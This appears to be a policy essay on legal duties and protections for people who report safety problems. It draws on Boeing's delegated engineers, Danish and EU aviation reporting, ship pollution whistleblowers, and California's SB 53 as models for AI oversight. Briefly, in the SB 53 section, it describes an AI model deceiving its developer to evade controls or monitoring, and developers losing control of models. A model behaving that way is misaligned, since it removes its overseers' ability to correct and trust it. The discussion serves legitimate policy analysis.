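The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that an airliner's design meets its safety regulations before the aircraft can carry passengers. It delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's staff, under an arrangement called an Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing has had one since 2009. The employees who approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts under this arrangement are called unit members. Boeing has more than 1,000 of them, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the 2024 report of an expert panel.

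Suppose Boeing's designers change part of the flight controls and prepare evidence that the new part meets the regulations. A unit member examines the evidence as an FAA engineer would, and she can refuse approval if she isn't satisfied. She is meant to represent the FAA in that decision, but Boeing pays her salary and decides whether to promote her.

Her position is stronger than an internal auditor's in one way, because a unit member can withhold an approval that the company needs, while an auditor can only tell people about a false invoice and hope that they act. But refusing may delay an aircraft that airlines are waiting for, so her colleagues have more reason to press her to change her mind.

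Boeing has tried to separate her from those colleagues by moving her unit into the company's safety office, away from the managers who run each aircraft programme. The panel found the separation incomplete. Some engineers still reported to their old supervisors and had little or no contact with their new ones, and Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure.

### The 737 MAX and the 2016 survey

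Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down, relied on a single sensor. Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee investigated for 18 months and published their findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

In June 2016, some Boeing engineers asked what MCAS would do if the sensor gave false readings, and whether pilots would struggle if the software activated repeatedly. Their colleagues largely dismissed these concerns or failed to address them adequately. According to Business Jet Traveler's summary of the committee's findings, some of the engineers who raised concerns were authorised to act for the FAA but did not report those concerns to it.

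Those engineers reported their concerns, but only inside the company. They may have accepted the answers they received, or been afraid to go further. They may also have seen their job as checking whether a design met the regulations, rather than warning the regulator about everything that worried them.

Some of the evidence of fear comes from a survey that Boeing ran in November 2016, at the height of the work to certify the MAX. A whistleblower gave the survey to the committee. More than 520 people with delegated duties took part. Of those who answered, 39 per cent believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80 per cent of that group had experienced it more than once. In their comments, respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between acting for the FAA and serving as Boeing's technical experts.

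Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that 97 per cent of employees in the survey understood the process for reporting undue pressure. Employees who stayed silent therefore probably knew about the internal channel. The figure doesn't show how many people used the channel, and the 39 per cent were describing pressure from the same company that ran it.

As with the surveys of internal auditors, people who had felt pressure may have been more willing to take part, and some of what they reported as pressure may have been honest disagreement. Even so, the people best placed to warn Boeing had done so two years before the first crash.

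Ed Pierson, a former senior manager at the factory that assembled the MAX, did go to the FAA, but found it slow to respond. He had no part in designing the plane. In the summer of 2018 he warned the head of the 737 programme that workers were tired and production was rushed, and advised halting the line. He retired that August. After the first crash, he wrote to the chief executive, the company's lawyers and the whole board, but the board never replied. After the second crash, he and his lawyers sent three letters to the head of the FAA. The agency took five months to arrange an interview, and did so only after members of Congress publicly pressed it to. The committee found no evidence that the production problems he described had contributed to either crash.

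### The 2020 certification law

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which gave the FAA the final decision on each person Boeing puts forward as a unit member (provision reproduced by CustomsMobile). Boeing can appoint someone provisionally for up to 30 days, but only if the FAA is satisfied with the company's safeguards.

The Act also made it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA, with a civil penalty for each violation (section 44742 of the federal transport code, published by FindLaw). The FAA can still take action against the company. In 2021, for example, Boeing agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations of undue pressure, dating back several years, at its North Charleston factory, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated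 Workforce*. Because a large company can easily afford such a sum, fining supervisors personally might be a stronger deterrent.

Unit members received a new duty to promptly report any interference with their work to an office the company designates. That office must investigate and send the FAA the report, the results of its investigation and a description of any action the company has taken. Like the bank cashier, the unit member reports internally, but the company must pass the report to the regulator, whereas the cashier's nominated officer can decide not to pass on a suspicion they judge unfounded.

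This duty covers interference with the engineer, but not the unsafe design that the interference may be meant to protect. Other rules cover dangerous designs and require aviation incidents to be reported. Section 44742 also sets no specific penalty for a unit member who does not report interference, and it relies on an office inside Boeing to pass the report on.

The definition of interference is also hard to meet. It covers "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would think were meant to influence the unit member improperly, and other duties that conflict with her work for the FAA. A supervisor who shouts at her until she signs has probably broken the law, but one who says nothing and gives her next interesting project to somebody else probably hasn't, at least under this section.

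### Reprisals short of dismissal

The reprisals that Boeing's unit members described to the 2024 panel were mostly less overt than BART's firing of its engineers. Congress had ordered the panel's review in the 2020 Act. The panel, which included NASA specialists in safety culture, read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, considered seven surveys and drew on over 250 interviews.

Some unit members told the panel that after they raised concerns about interference or retaliation, their managers treated them differently or made changes to their assignments that they had not requested. The panel thought a decision unfavourable to Boeing could still limit an engineer's career. It accepted that moving the unit into the safety office had reduced the opportunities for reprisal, but some remained, especially through salaries and the rankings that help decide whom the company lays off first.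 ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* adds that some employees did not get a raise they had expected after they brought up safety concerns. Boeing responded that it strictly prohibits retaliation.

Like cuts to an audit department, these measures are hard to prove retaliatory. A dismissed engineer can challenge a specific decision, but one who did not get a raise has to show what would have happened if she had approved the part. Some of the changes that unit members reported may have been unrelated to their concerns, and the panel did not investigate individual complaints as a court would. But an engineer who believes a colleague was denied a raise for refusing to approve a part may hesitate to refuse one herself, even if she is wrong about the reason.

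An engineer's normal supervisor, who influenced her pay and career, also took part in Boeing's yearly audit of how well she did her work for the FAA. The panel thought this could undermine her independence and advised Boeing and the FAA to consider leaving such supervisors out of the audit.

A company could also leave an engineer in her job but stop using her as a unit member. She would lose the power to withhold approval, much as an internal auditor stops learning about problems when executives no longer invite her to meetings. Overruling her takes away that power for a single decision. FAA staff described cases in which Boeing and FAA managers made agreements that overruled both a unit member and the FAA team overseeing the unit, without consulting either. An engineer who expects this may see little point in refusing approval, because she would face the consequences and the part would go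 ahead anyway.

The panel also found that managers could end up investigating safety reports from within their own chain of command, which made some employees hesitate to report concerns. Many employees distrusted the anonymity promised by Speak Up, Boeing's main reporting system, and preferred to tell their own manager. Concerns raised that way did not consistently reach the company's safety records.

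The FAA had meanwhile asked some unit members for information about matters outside their delegated work, such as Boeing's control of its suppliers. The panel told the FAA to stop. Colleagues who see a unit member as a general informant may stop talking to her. Some engineers were already reluctant to discuss compliance across the line between the unit and the rest of the company, which makes it harder for a unit member to notice a problem early. A treaty body that relied on AI safety staff for information about their laboratory would have to be careful not to discourage colleagues from talking to them.

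### Whether the fear has eased

In a short statement, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, most of which were for Boeing.

Surveys suggest that pressure on Boeing's safety engineers has fallen since the crashes, but they don't show by how much. In 2019, 44 per cent of the safety engineers Boeing surveyed reported undue pressure and 37 per cent were concerned about retaliation, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*. In a later survey, 49 per cent said interference by managers had eased, 45 per cent saw no change and 6 per cent thought it was worse. Broderick's *Survey Flags Concerns Within Boeing’s FAA Designees* reported that, in an independent but Boeing-backed survey, nearly a quarter of unit members still feared retaliation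 if they raised safety concerns.

In 2021 the FAA itself interviewed 32 of the about 1,400 people involved in the delegated work, and 11 voiced concerns (Aviación al Día, 2021). Even if the FAA chose them at random, the sample is so small that the true share with concerns could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half.

A fall from 37 per cent to about 25 per cent would be real progress if the two surveys asked the same question of similar people, but some of it may reflect changes in staff. The panel noted that many of the most experienced employees had left or retired during the pandemic, and their replacements would have had less time to experience pressure or hear about it.

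According to Airways, an early survey of Boeing employees found that only 27 per cent would highly recommend the company as a place to work, and highlighted the difficulty of raising concerns without fear of retaliation. The most recent figures come from Boeing's own company-wide survey in November 2025. Boeing's *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026) reports that employees were more positive on every question repeated from nine months before. Unit members are a small part of the workforce, so their fear of reprisal could have stayed the same while the company's average improved.

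### Whether codes make engineers report more

Neither the BART case nor the Boeing surveys can show whether engineers who know their code, or who hold a licence, report dangers more often than other engineers do. Unger judged that the BART engineers followed the code, but they might have done the same if there had been no code. The Boeing surveys measured pressure and fear among people with delegated duties, not how many of those who saw a danger reported it.

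Boeing's records would not supply the answer, because they leave out many of the concerns that employees raise with their managers. A researcher could instead ask licensed and unlicensed engineers on the same projects about the same known defects, and check their answers against emails and test reports. Even then, any difference between the groups might arise because the licensed engineers were older or more senior. Seifert found that auditors and accountants responded much alike to the same facts, which is also a reason to doubt that a professional role has much effect by itself.

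Researchers could also follow engineers before and after they join the unit to see whether they become more likely to report a given kind of fault. That would remove most differences in character between those who have the duty and those who don't. But an engineer who joins the unit also gets new evidence to review and regular contact with the FAA, so any increase in reporting might come from this access rather than the duty.

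## Treaties that make named people report

Boeing's engineers get their reporting duties from an American statute and their profession's code. Some similar duties begin with a treaty, in which governments agree on a rule, and a law then places the duty on particular people, such as pilots or ships' engineers. A treaty on AI would probably have to work the same way, because treaties normally bind states. An employee who ignores a treaty usually breaks no law unless her own country has made doing so an offence.

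### From the Chicago Convention to the control tower

The Chicago Convention of 1944 set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), whose safety standards appear in annexes to the treaty. The annexes require governments to run incident reporting systems but do not oblige individual air traffic controllers to report anything.

In 2003 the European Union adopted a directive that required each member state to set up a compulsory system for reporting aviation safety incidents, but the rules differed from country to country. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) replaced the directive in November 2015. A regulation applies directly in every member state, so an air traffic controller in Lisbon now has the same duty to report as one in Warsaw. National governments still set the penalties for breaching that duty.

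If a controller clears an aircraft to land while another is still on the runway, and the pilot notices in time and climbs away, the controller and the pilot must both report the incident within 72 hours, unless exceptional circumstances prevent it. The regulation also covers people who design, build or maintain aircraft, people who certify that an aircraft is fit to fly, airport safety staff, and ground crews who fuel and de-ice planes. A European counterpart of Boeing's delegated engineers would therefore have to report a dangerous structural defect, whereas the duty that Congress gave Boeing's unit members in 2020 concerns interference with their work.

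The report goes to the employer's own reporting system "or, failing that," to a national authority or the EU's aviation safety agency. The employer then has 72 hours to pass it on. Like the British bank cashier, the controller must therefore report even if his employer has never set up a channel. The regulation does not specify whether he may bypass an existing channel he distrusts.

The regulation also bars his employer from punishing him because of what he reported, and the same protection covers anyone the report mentions. National authorities should not prosecute an unintended breach that they learned of only from the report, although national criminal law can override this. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk. Names must stay out of the national database. People who believe their employer has punished them can complain to a body that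 each country must designate, and they may also inform the European Commission.

Reports under these rules rose by about 45 per cent, from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020). But most member states do not record compulsory and voluntary reports separately, so the Commission could not tell how well people with a duty to report had complied. Some of the increase may also reflect heavier air traffic or employers that had only recently set up reporting systems.

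### Denmark's reform of 2001

Denmark offers a clearer before-and-after comparison because its parliament changed the rules for a small group of people all at once. Until 2001, Danish pilots could report safety problems voluntarily, but the law did not stop journalists from obtaining their reports or prosecutors from using them. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), air traffic controllers were not reporting when aircraft came too close together because they expected to be punished, especially if they were partly at fault.

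In 2000 the chairman of the controllers' association described the problem on national television, and a parliamentary committee invited the profession to explain its case. The law that followed had three parts:

- **Duty.** Pilots, controllers, certified mechanics and certified airports must report, and anyone who fails to do so risks a fine.
- **Immunity.** Someone who reports within 72 hours is safe from prosecution and discipline, unless the case involves an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.
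- **Confidentiality.** The press cannot obtain the reports, and an official who reveals a reporter's identity commits an offence.

Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). Most of the increase probably came from minor events that nobody had reported before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose about threefold, from 15 to between 40 and 50. Pilots' reports rose by more than 75 per cent, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented to an ICAO conference.

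The increase lasted. Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*, put the average at about 3,700 reports a year over more than five years. He was a director at the Danish aviation authority, which had reason to present its own reform favourably. He also described how the reports revealed that private pilots were straying onto runways, mostly at one airport with a complicated layout. The authority ran a safety campaign in the autumn of 2002. Recorded cases rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. Total reporting held steady, so pilots probably were straying onto runways less often.

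### Which part of the reform worked

All three parts took effect together, so it is impossible to tell from the totals which of them persuaded people to report. An earlier episode in Denmark gives some evidence about confidentiality. In 1997 the country's freedom of information act forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of its reports. By 1998, Christensen said, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. Reporting was voluntary throughout, so a change in the duty to report cannot explain the fall. But publicity may have made people fear prosecution as well as embarrassment, so the episode does not completely isolate the effect of confidentiality.

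A simple calculation suggests how the duty and the immunity may have worked together. Suppose a controller's mistake has brought two aircraft too close, and the authorities will hear of it only if he or the pilot reports it. To him, being punished for the mistake would be as bad as losing ten weeks' pay. If he has immunity, reporting would lead only to retraining and embarrassment, which would be as bad as losing one week's pay. The fine for breaking a duty to report is two weeks' pay.

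Let q be the chance that the pilot reports. If the controller stays silent, his expected loss is 10q weeks' pay, or 12q if he has a duty to report. If he reports, he loses ten weeks' pay without immunity, or one week's pay with it. He is better off reporting when that loss is smaller than his expected loss from staying silent.

| Rules | Controller reports if the pilot's chance of reporting is above |
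|---|---|
| No duty and no immunity | Never |
| Duty only | 83% |
| Immunity only | 10% |
| Duty and immunity | 8% |

With these invented figures, immunity makes far more difference than the fine. But the duty also applies to the pilot, which gives the controller another reason to report. Suppose a pilot without a duty would report one such mistake in twenty. The controller would then stay silent even with immunity, but would report if the duty raised the pilot's chance to one in two. The Danish rules encourage the controller to report because, as SKYbrary explains, a pilot's report does not incriminate the controller as long as the controller reports the same event.

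The calculation leaves out a fourth change. Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, set up a department with six investigators and recording specialists, let controllers report by computer, and told each controller what the investigators had concluded. Some controllers may have started reporting because someone would now read their reports.

Experience elsewhere in Europe suggests that a duty to report achieves little if people don't trust the protection. The 2003 directive made reporting compulsory, but the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) says people reporting under it still feared repercussions. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, blamed poor reporting rates on the lack of such protection in most European states, according to FlightGlobal. Both accounts fit the Danish evidence, but both organisations favoured stronger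 protection, and neither account measures how many incidents went unreported.

Denmark's success is also narrow. Most of these reports concern honest mistakes, often the reporter's own, and both the employer and the government wanted to hear about them. Immunity removes a controller's fear of being punished for his mistake. It would do less for an internal auditor whose chief executive has invented a sale, because the auditor has done nothing wrong and fears her employer's anger instead.

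### Oil record books and engine-room crews

On ships, the person who must report an offence is often the one hiding it. Oily water collects in the engine room, and the crew must either clean it before discharging it or deliver it to a facility on land. Both take time and money, so some crews secretly pump it into the sea. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, requires ships above 400 gross tons to keep an oil record book, where the officers in charge log what happens to oil and oily waste.

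Congress turned the treaty into American law through the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships. The Act covers American ships, as well as foreign commercial ships in American waters, and makes a knowing violation a felony. If a ship arrives in an American port with a false record book, prosecutors can charge the company over the book even if the crew dumped the oil thousands of miles away.

Proving that a ship's record book is false usually requires help from the crew. In January 2014 a crewman on the *Selene Leader*, a Japanese-operated cargo ship, filmed illegal discharges and gave the video to the US Coast Guard. The chief engineer had falsified the record book, destroyed documents and told his subordinates to lie, according to Metroforensics' *Whistleblower awarded $250,000 for helping U.S. Coast Guard catch polluter* (2015), which reposted an account of a Justice Department announcement.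 A judge sentenced the operator to pay $1.8 million.

The Act lets a court give informants up to half of a fine, which can be a very large sum for a sailor. In 2007, a dozen crew members received $437,500 each for helping to convict the tanker company Overseas Shipholding Group, which had to pay $37 million, according to the Center for Public Integrity. In another case, a court fined the shipping company Reederei Karl Schlueter $1 million and an individual defendant $5,000 over a false record book. Four crew members shared $502,000, an average of about $125,000 each, which was far more than the individual's fine.

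Pollock Cohen, an American law firm that represents whistleblowers, says they were involved in 76 per cent of successful cases under the Act between 1993 and 2017 and received 28.8 per cent of the fines on average. The firm has an interest in promoting such figures, but the Justice Department has also attributed more than half of its prosecutions over oily water equipment to whistleblowers, according to Maritime Professional's *Whistleblower Awards* (2012).

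These cases are poor evidence that a duty makes people report. On the *Selene Leader*, the officer responsible for honest records lied, and a crewman under him told the truth. Some of the informants against Overseas Shipholding were engineers, who may have had to make honest entries in the book themselves, but that duty did not require them to telephone the Coast Guard. The money and the presence of an interested foreign government probably mattered more.

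The duty to keep records still helped prosecutors. Without the record book, they would have to prove where and when a ship discharged its oil. Instead, they can use a crewman's video of a bypass pipe to show that an officer's signed entry is false. A treaty could apply the same method to AI developers by requiring a named manager to sign a log of large training runs, so that any colleague could expose a false entry.

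### The designated person ashore

Sailors also have an official channel inside their company. The International Safety Management Code, which is compulsory under a separate treaty on safety at sea, requires a shipping company to appoint a "designated person ashore", who monitors safety and pollution on its ships and has direct access to its top managers. A crewman who distrusts his captain can contact the designated person, though that person also works for the company. The country where a ship is registered enforces the Code.

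*Whistleblower Awards* describes a complaint that rewards encourage sailors to skip this channel. A crewman who tells the designated person about a bypass pipe may get it removed within days, but he earns nothing. If he waits to report it until the ship reaches the United States, he may earn several hundred thousand dollars, but the ship may go on polluting in the meantime. In a few cases, informants gathered evidence for months.

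That criticism assumes the company would have acted. One engineer in the Overseas Shipholding case had already alleged wrongdoing, and the company was sending him home to the Philippines. He contacted the Coast Guard on the way, with help from a hotel clerk in Wilmington, North Carolina. In a brief that appears in slides published by the Environmental Law Institute (2019), the Justice Department defended the awards as reflecting "the realities of life at sea", where a crew member takes a risk by reporting. A sailor lives for months with the people he accuses and may never get another contract.

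The Act already lets the judge set the amount, so a court could partly address the critics' concern by paying a larger share to informants who reported promptly, while excusing delay by those who had good reason to distrust the company.

### Auditors and foreign bribes

The OECD's anti-bribery convention obliges countries to make it a crime to bribe foreign officials, but leaves national law to determine who must report a bribe. The OECD also recommends that countries require external auditors to tell a company's management about signs of such bribery, and that they consider requiring auditors to tell the authorities. South Africa has gone further than requiring auditors to tell management, because they must report a senior manager's bribe to the regulator.

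An auditor's own government may not fully welcome such a report, because the bribe harmed another country's citizens while the contract it won may have brought jobs and tax revenue home. The government could pass the law the convention requires but assign few investigators to enforce it. Rihan said the regulator in Dubai wanted his findings hidden, which suggests what an auditor may face when an important local industry is involved.

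### When the government does not want the report

In most of these systems, the report goes to a government that wants it. The Danish authorities wanted reports of near misses because they could not prevent accidents without them. The United States had no reason to protect a Japanese shipping company that had deceived its inspectors. If a company hid an AI programme from a government that was trying to comply with a treaty, the aviation rules would be a sensible model. The government could require safety staff to report, give them immunity for their own work on the programme, and punish managers who retaliated.

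None of this would work the same way if the government ran the programme. It would control the office that received reports, the prosecutors who enforced the duty and the courts meant to protect people who obeyed it. Under the EU's aviation rules, an air traffic controller whose employer has no reporting system reports to a public authority. For a safety tester in a secret state laboratory, that authority would be part of the same government that ran the laboratory.

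The tester would also lack the Danish controller's reason to report, which is that silence could cost him up to twelve weeks' pay. A government would be very unlikely to punish its staff for keeping its own secret, while the penalty for disclosing a state secret might be many years in prison. If she considered only her own interests, a legal duty to report would not change her decision. She might still report because she thought the programme was wrong, or because she expected a later government to prosecute those who had stayed silent.

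Even governments with good intentions find it hard to protect people who report. Denmark's aviation authority exposed its pilots in 1997 because another Danish law required it to. A country that joined an AI treaty would likewise need to change its secrecy laws, or testers could break them by making the reports the treaty requires. EU members have also been slow to set up the bodies meant to protect people in aviation who report. The Commission sent ten formal warnings and one further notice to governments that had not complied, according to EU Monitor. Those governments had little to hide, and the Commission can take them to court. A treaty body would probably have less power over a state with a covert programme.

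American ship prosecutions come closest to solving this problem, because the informant can go to any foreign government willing to listen, without depending on his employer, his own country or the country where the ship is registered. But that government can inspect the ship, fine its owner and pay the informant because the ship has come into one of its ports. A secret data centre stays on the territory of the state that built it and protects it. Proposals for citizens to report arms violations face the same difficulty. A foreign inspectorate might receive a tester's message, but it could not enter the building to check her story, and it would have no fine from which to pay her.

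## How the law protects people whose job is to report

A tester who found someone to receive her report would still need protection from her employer. American law has often protected people less when reporting is their job, because courts have treated their reports as ordinary work. Lawyers call a disclosure that someone makes as part of their normal work "duty speech".

### A prosecutor's memo

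Richard Ceballos, a deputy district attorney in Los Angeles, reviewed a search warrant after a defence lawyer complained about it. He concluded that the sworn statement used to obtain the warrant contained serious misrepresentations. He wrote a memo recommending that his supervisors drop the case, but they went ahead with it. Ceballos said they then reassigned him, transferred him to another courthouse and denied him a promotion.

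Ceballos sued under the First Amendment, which gives government employees some protection when they speak as citizens on matters of public concern. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four. It held that employees who speak as part of their official duties are not speaking as citizens, so the Constitution does not stop their employer from disciplining them for what they say. Both sides agreed that writing such memos was part of Ceballos's job.

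Ceballos might have had a better claim if he had written to a newspaper. Justice John Paul Stevens objected in his dissent that the ruling gave employees a reason to go public before talking to their superiors.

The First Amendment restrains the government, so the ruling does not directly affect staff at a private AI company. It would affect a tester at an American government laboratory, because her risk assessments would be official work, as the memo was. She would have to rely on a whistleblowing statute instead of the First Amendment.

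### Federal employees from 2001 to 2017

The main statute for federal employees, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, already had the same gap. In *Huffman v. Office of Personnel Management* (2001), a federal appeals court ruled that the Act did not cover reports that employees made through normal channels as part of their normal duties.

Suppose a federal auditor and a federal clerk each told a supervisor about the same false invoice. After *Huffman*, the Whistleblower Protection Act protected the clerk but not the auditor, because checking invoices was the auditor's job. The auditor could gain protection by reporting the invoice outside normal channels, for example to the police.

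Congress reversed most of this in the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012. Disclosures made as part of an employee's normal duties regained protection, but only if a manager had acted in reprisal for them. Other federal whistleblowers had to show only that their disclosure contributed to the action taken against them, and it was enough to show that the manager knew about the disclosure and acted soon afterwards.

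In 2017 Congress narrowed the extra proof requirement to employees whose principal job function is to regularly investigate and disclose wrongdoing. A nurse at a veterans' hospital who reports a dosing error during her shift needs only the ordinary proof, while an investigator in an inspector general's office needs the extra proof, even though the government hired her to find wrongdoing. It is unclear whether a federal AI tester would need the extra proof, because measuring what a model can do may not count as investigating wrongdoing.

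### Compliance staff at private companies

The United States has no general whistleblowing law for private employees. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research institute LawAI, describes separate statutes for railways, food companies and other industries, which differ in the reports they cover and the remedies they offer.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report shareholder fraud. In 2010 the Labor Department's review board rejected the argument that the Act protects only employees who go beyond their assigned duties. So if the furniture company were listed on a stock exchange, its internal auditor could rely on the Act after reporting the false sale to her director.

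In the Act's early years, protection depended more on who employed the reporter. Two of the senators behind the whistleblower provision complained that narrow readings of it had led to the dismissal of over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2026). Congress extended the protection to subsidiaries in 2010.

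Compliance staff have had more trouble getting protection under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep a share of the money. The Act prohibits retaliation, but in the 1990s several appeals courts presumed that a compliance officer who questioned a bill was just doing her job. To be protected, she had to make clear to her employer that she was going further, for instance by preparing a lawsuit. In 2009 Congress extended this protection to efforts to stop violations, and courts have since disagreed about how much of the presumption still applies.

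Rewards are a separate matter from protection. Under the award rules that the SEC adopted in 2011, internal auditors and compliance officers generally cannot receive an award for information they learned through their work. There are three exceptions:

- The employee reasonably believes that telling the SEC is necessary to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or its investors.
- She reasonably believes that the company is obstructing an investigation.
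- At least 120 days have passed since she told the audit committee, the chief legal or compliance officer, or her supervisor.

Without these limits, an auditor could keep a finding from the company and report it to the SEC for a reward, much as some sailors were accused of waiting to report until their ship reached America. The 120-day exception gives the company time to act on her finding. In 2014 the SEC paid more than $300,000 to an employee with audit and compliance duties whose company had not acted in that time.

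### Whether routine work deserves equal protection

There is a good argument for giving duty speech less protection. A laboratory must be able to tell a tester that her risk assessment rests on a faulty experiment, and to promote a colleague whose assessments are better. If the law protected every warning she wrote, she could challenge almost any bad appraisal as retaliation. The same protection would give a salesman who reports one danger in his career far less power over his employer.

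Ganz and Koch (2026) take the opposite view in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide published in July 2026. Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns from inside AI companies. Ganz and Koch point out that safety researchers, evaluators and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) routinely raise concerns as part of their jobs. If the law leaves out duty speech, an employer can argue that these people were "merely doing their job" and so have no protection. They want the law to protect these workers' disclosures "without heightened scrutiny", so a tester would have to prove no more than anyone else.

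Under the standard of proof they recommend, the tester would first have to show that her disclosure probably contributed to her dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That addresses much of the employer's worry, because a company with good records of her faulty experiments could still dismiss her for them.

They also recommend that the law presume any punishment within 90 days of a protected disclosure was retaliation, which brings the worry back. The salesman would have this advantage for 90 days, but a tester who found a serious danger every month would have it for as long as she kept the job. The company would have to overcome the presumption every time it gave her a bad appraisal. A legislature could avoid this by giving duty speech the ordinary standard of proof but not applying the presumption until she had told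 her superiors about a danger and they had failed to deal with it.

As evidence of the value of whistleblowers, Ganz and Koch's guide cites an estimate that they expose 40 per cent of fraud in other industries, while internal audits expose 16.5 per cent. Internal auditors are role reporters, so the comparison gives little support for the value of having a reporting role. It also doesn't show how many of the whistleblowers had legal protection or would have kept quiet without it.

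### California's covered employees

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, takes almost the opposite approach to *Huffman*. An employee needs a safety role to qualify for the Act's widest protection. A "covered employee" must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1107*; FindLaw).

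LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death, injury or loss of property.
2. A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured.
4. Outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

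The Act covers a tester because of her job, so a developer could hardly argue that it excludes her warning just because writing it was part of that job. California's general whistleblowing law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, explicitly protects employees who report legal violations, whether or not making the report is part of their duties.

Together, the two laws protect any employee of an AI developer who reports a violation of the law, including a breach of SB 53 itself. For example, they protect a salesman who reports the company to the Attorney General for publishing a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. But if a danger breaks no law, only covered employees are protected for reporting it.

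It is unclear how many people that includes. LawAI points out that stealing a model's weights can be a critical safety incident, so anyone who works on information security might qualify. But a court could read the definition narrowly and include only the safety team, or only its members who deal with catastrophic risks. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

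The Act generally does not protect contractors, although LawAI says AI companies often use them for red-teaming and safety evaluation. A contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is really an employee. The Act does not protect the staff of outside evaluation companies at all, even when they help a government investigation.

The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A tester who expected 49 people to be hurt would not meet the threshold, nor would one who expected hundreds of deaths across separate small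 incidents. LawAI worries that people will keep quiet because they cannot work out whether a new kind of risk is large enough.

The definition also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so a tester on a secret federal programme might lack this protection unless she could show the programme was illegal.

### Where a covered employee can report

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a problem to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. She does not have to report it inside the company first.

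Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must send the person who made the report monthly updates and tell the board about reports and responses every quarter, so the board hears about a tester's warning even if her manager objects. She has the clearest set of people to report to of anyone described so far.

One weakness of the Act is that a tester may use the internal channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but is protected from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause" for that belief. An honest tester whose evidence turned out to be thin could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under the Act if somebody discovered her identity and the company punished her.

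The fine for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. The employee can also sue for damages and ask a court to block the retaliation. LawAI expects such lawsuits to deter companies more than the fine does.

A report outside the company may not lead to much. According to LawAI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. Ganz and Koch noted in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the Attorney General's office had announced it was hiring an AI expert.

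### Duties that apply only to the company

SB 53 gives a tester the right to report safely but does not require her to tell anyone about a critical safety incident she sees. The developer must report such an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Other state laws follow the same pattern. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks. SB 315 will require developers to have independent audits from January 2028, and large developers will need a disclosure statement on file with the state to operate a frontier model there (METR, 2026).

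In California, employees help to enforce the company's duty to report incidents. Suppose a developer discovers that a model has deceived it and decides to keep this secret. The ordinary deadline for reporting is about two weeks after the discovery, and until it passes, a salesman who knows about the incident may have no violation to report. After that, he can safely tell the Attorney General. A covered employee can do so earlier if she has reasonable cause to believe that the model poses a catastrophic danger.

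The company's duties are lighter before any harm occurs. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services quarterly summaries of their risk assessments, but LawAI notes that no rule requires a company to report a specific and substantial danger when it finds one. The state will learn of such a danger promptly only if a covered employee chooses to report it.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

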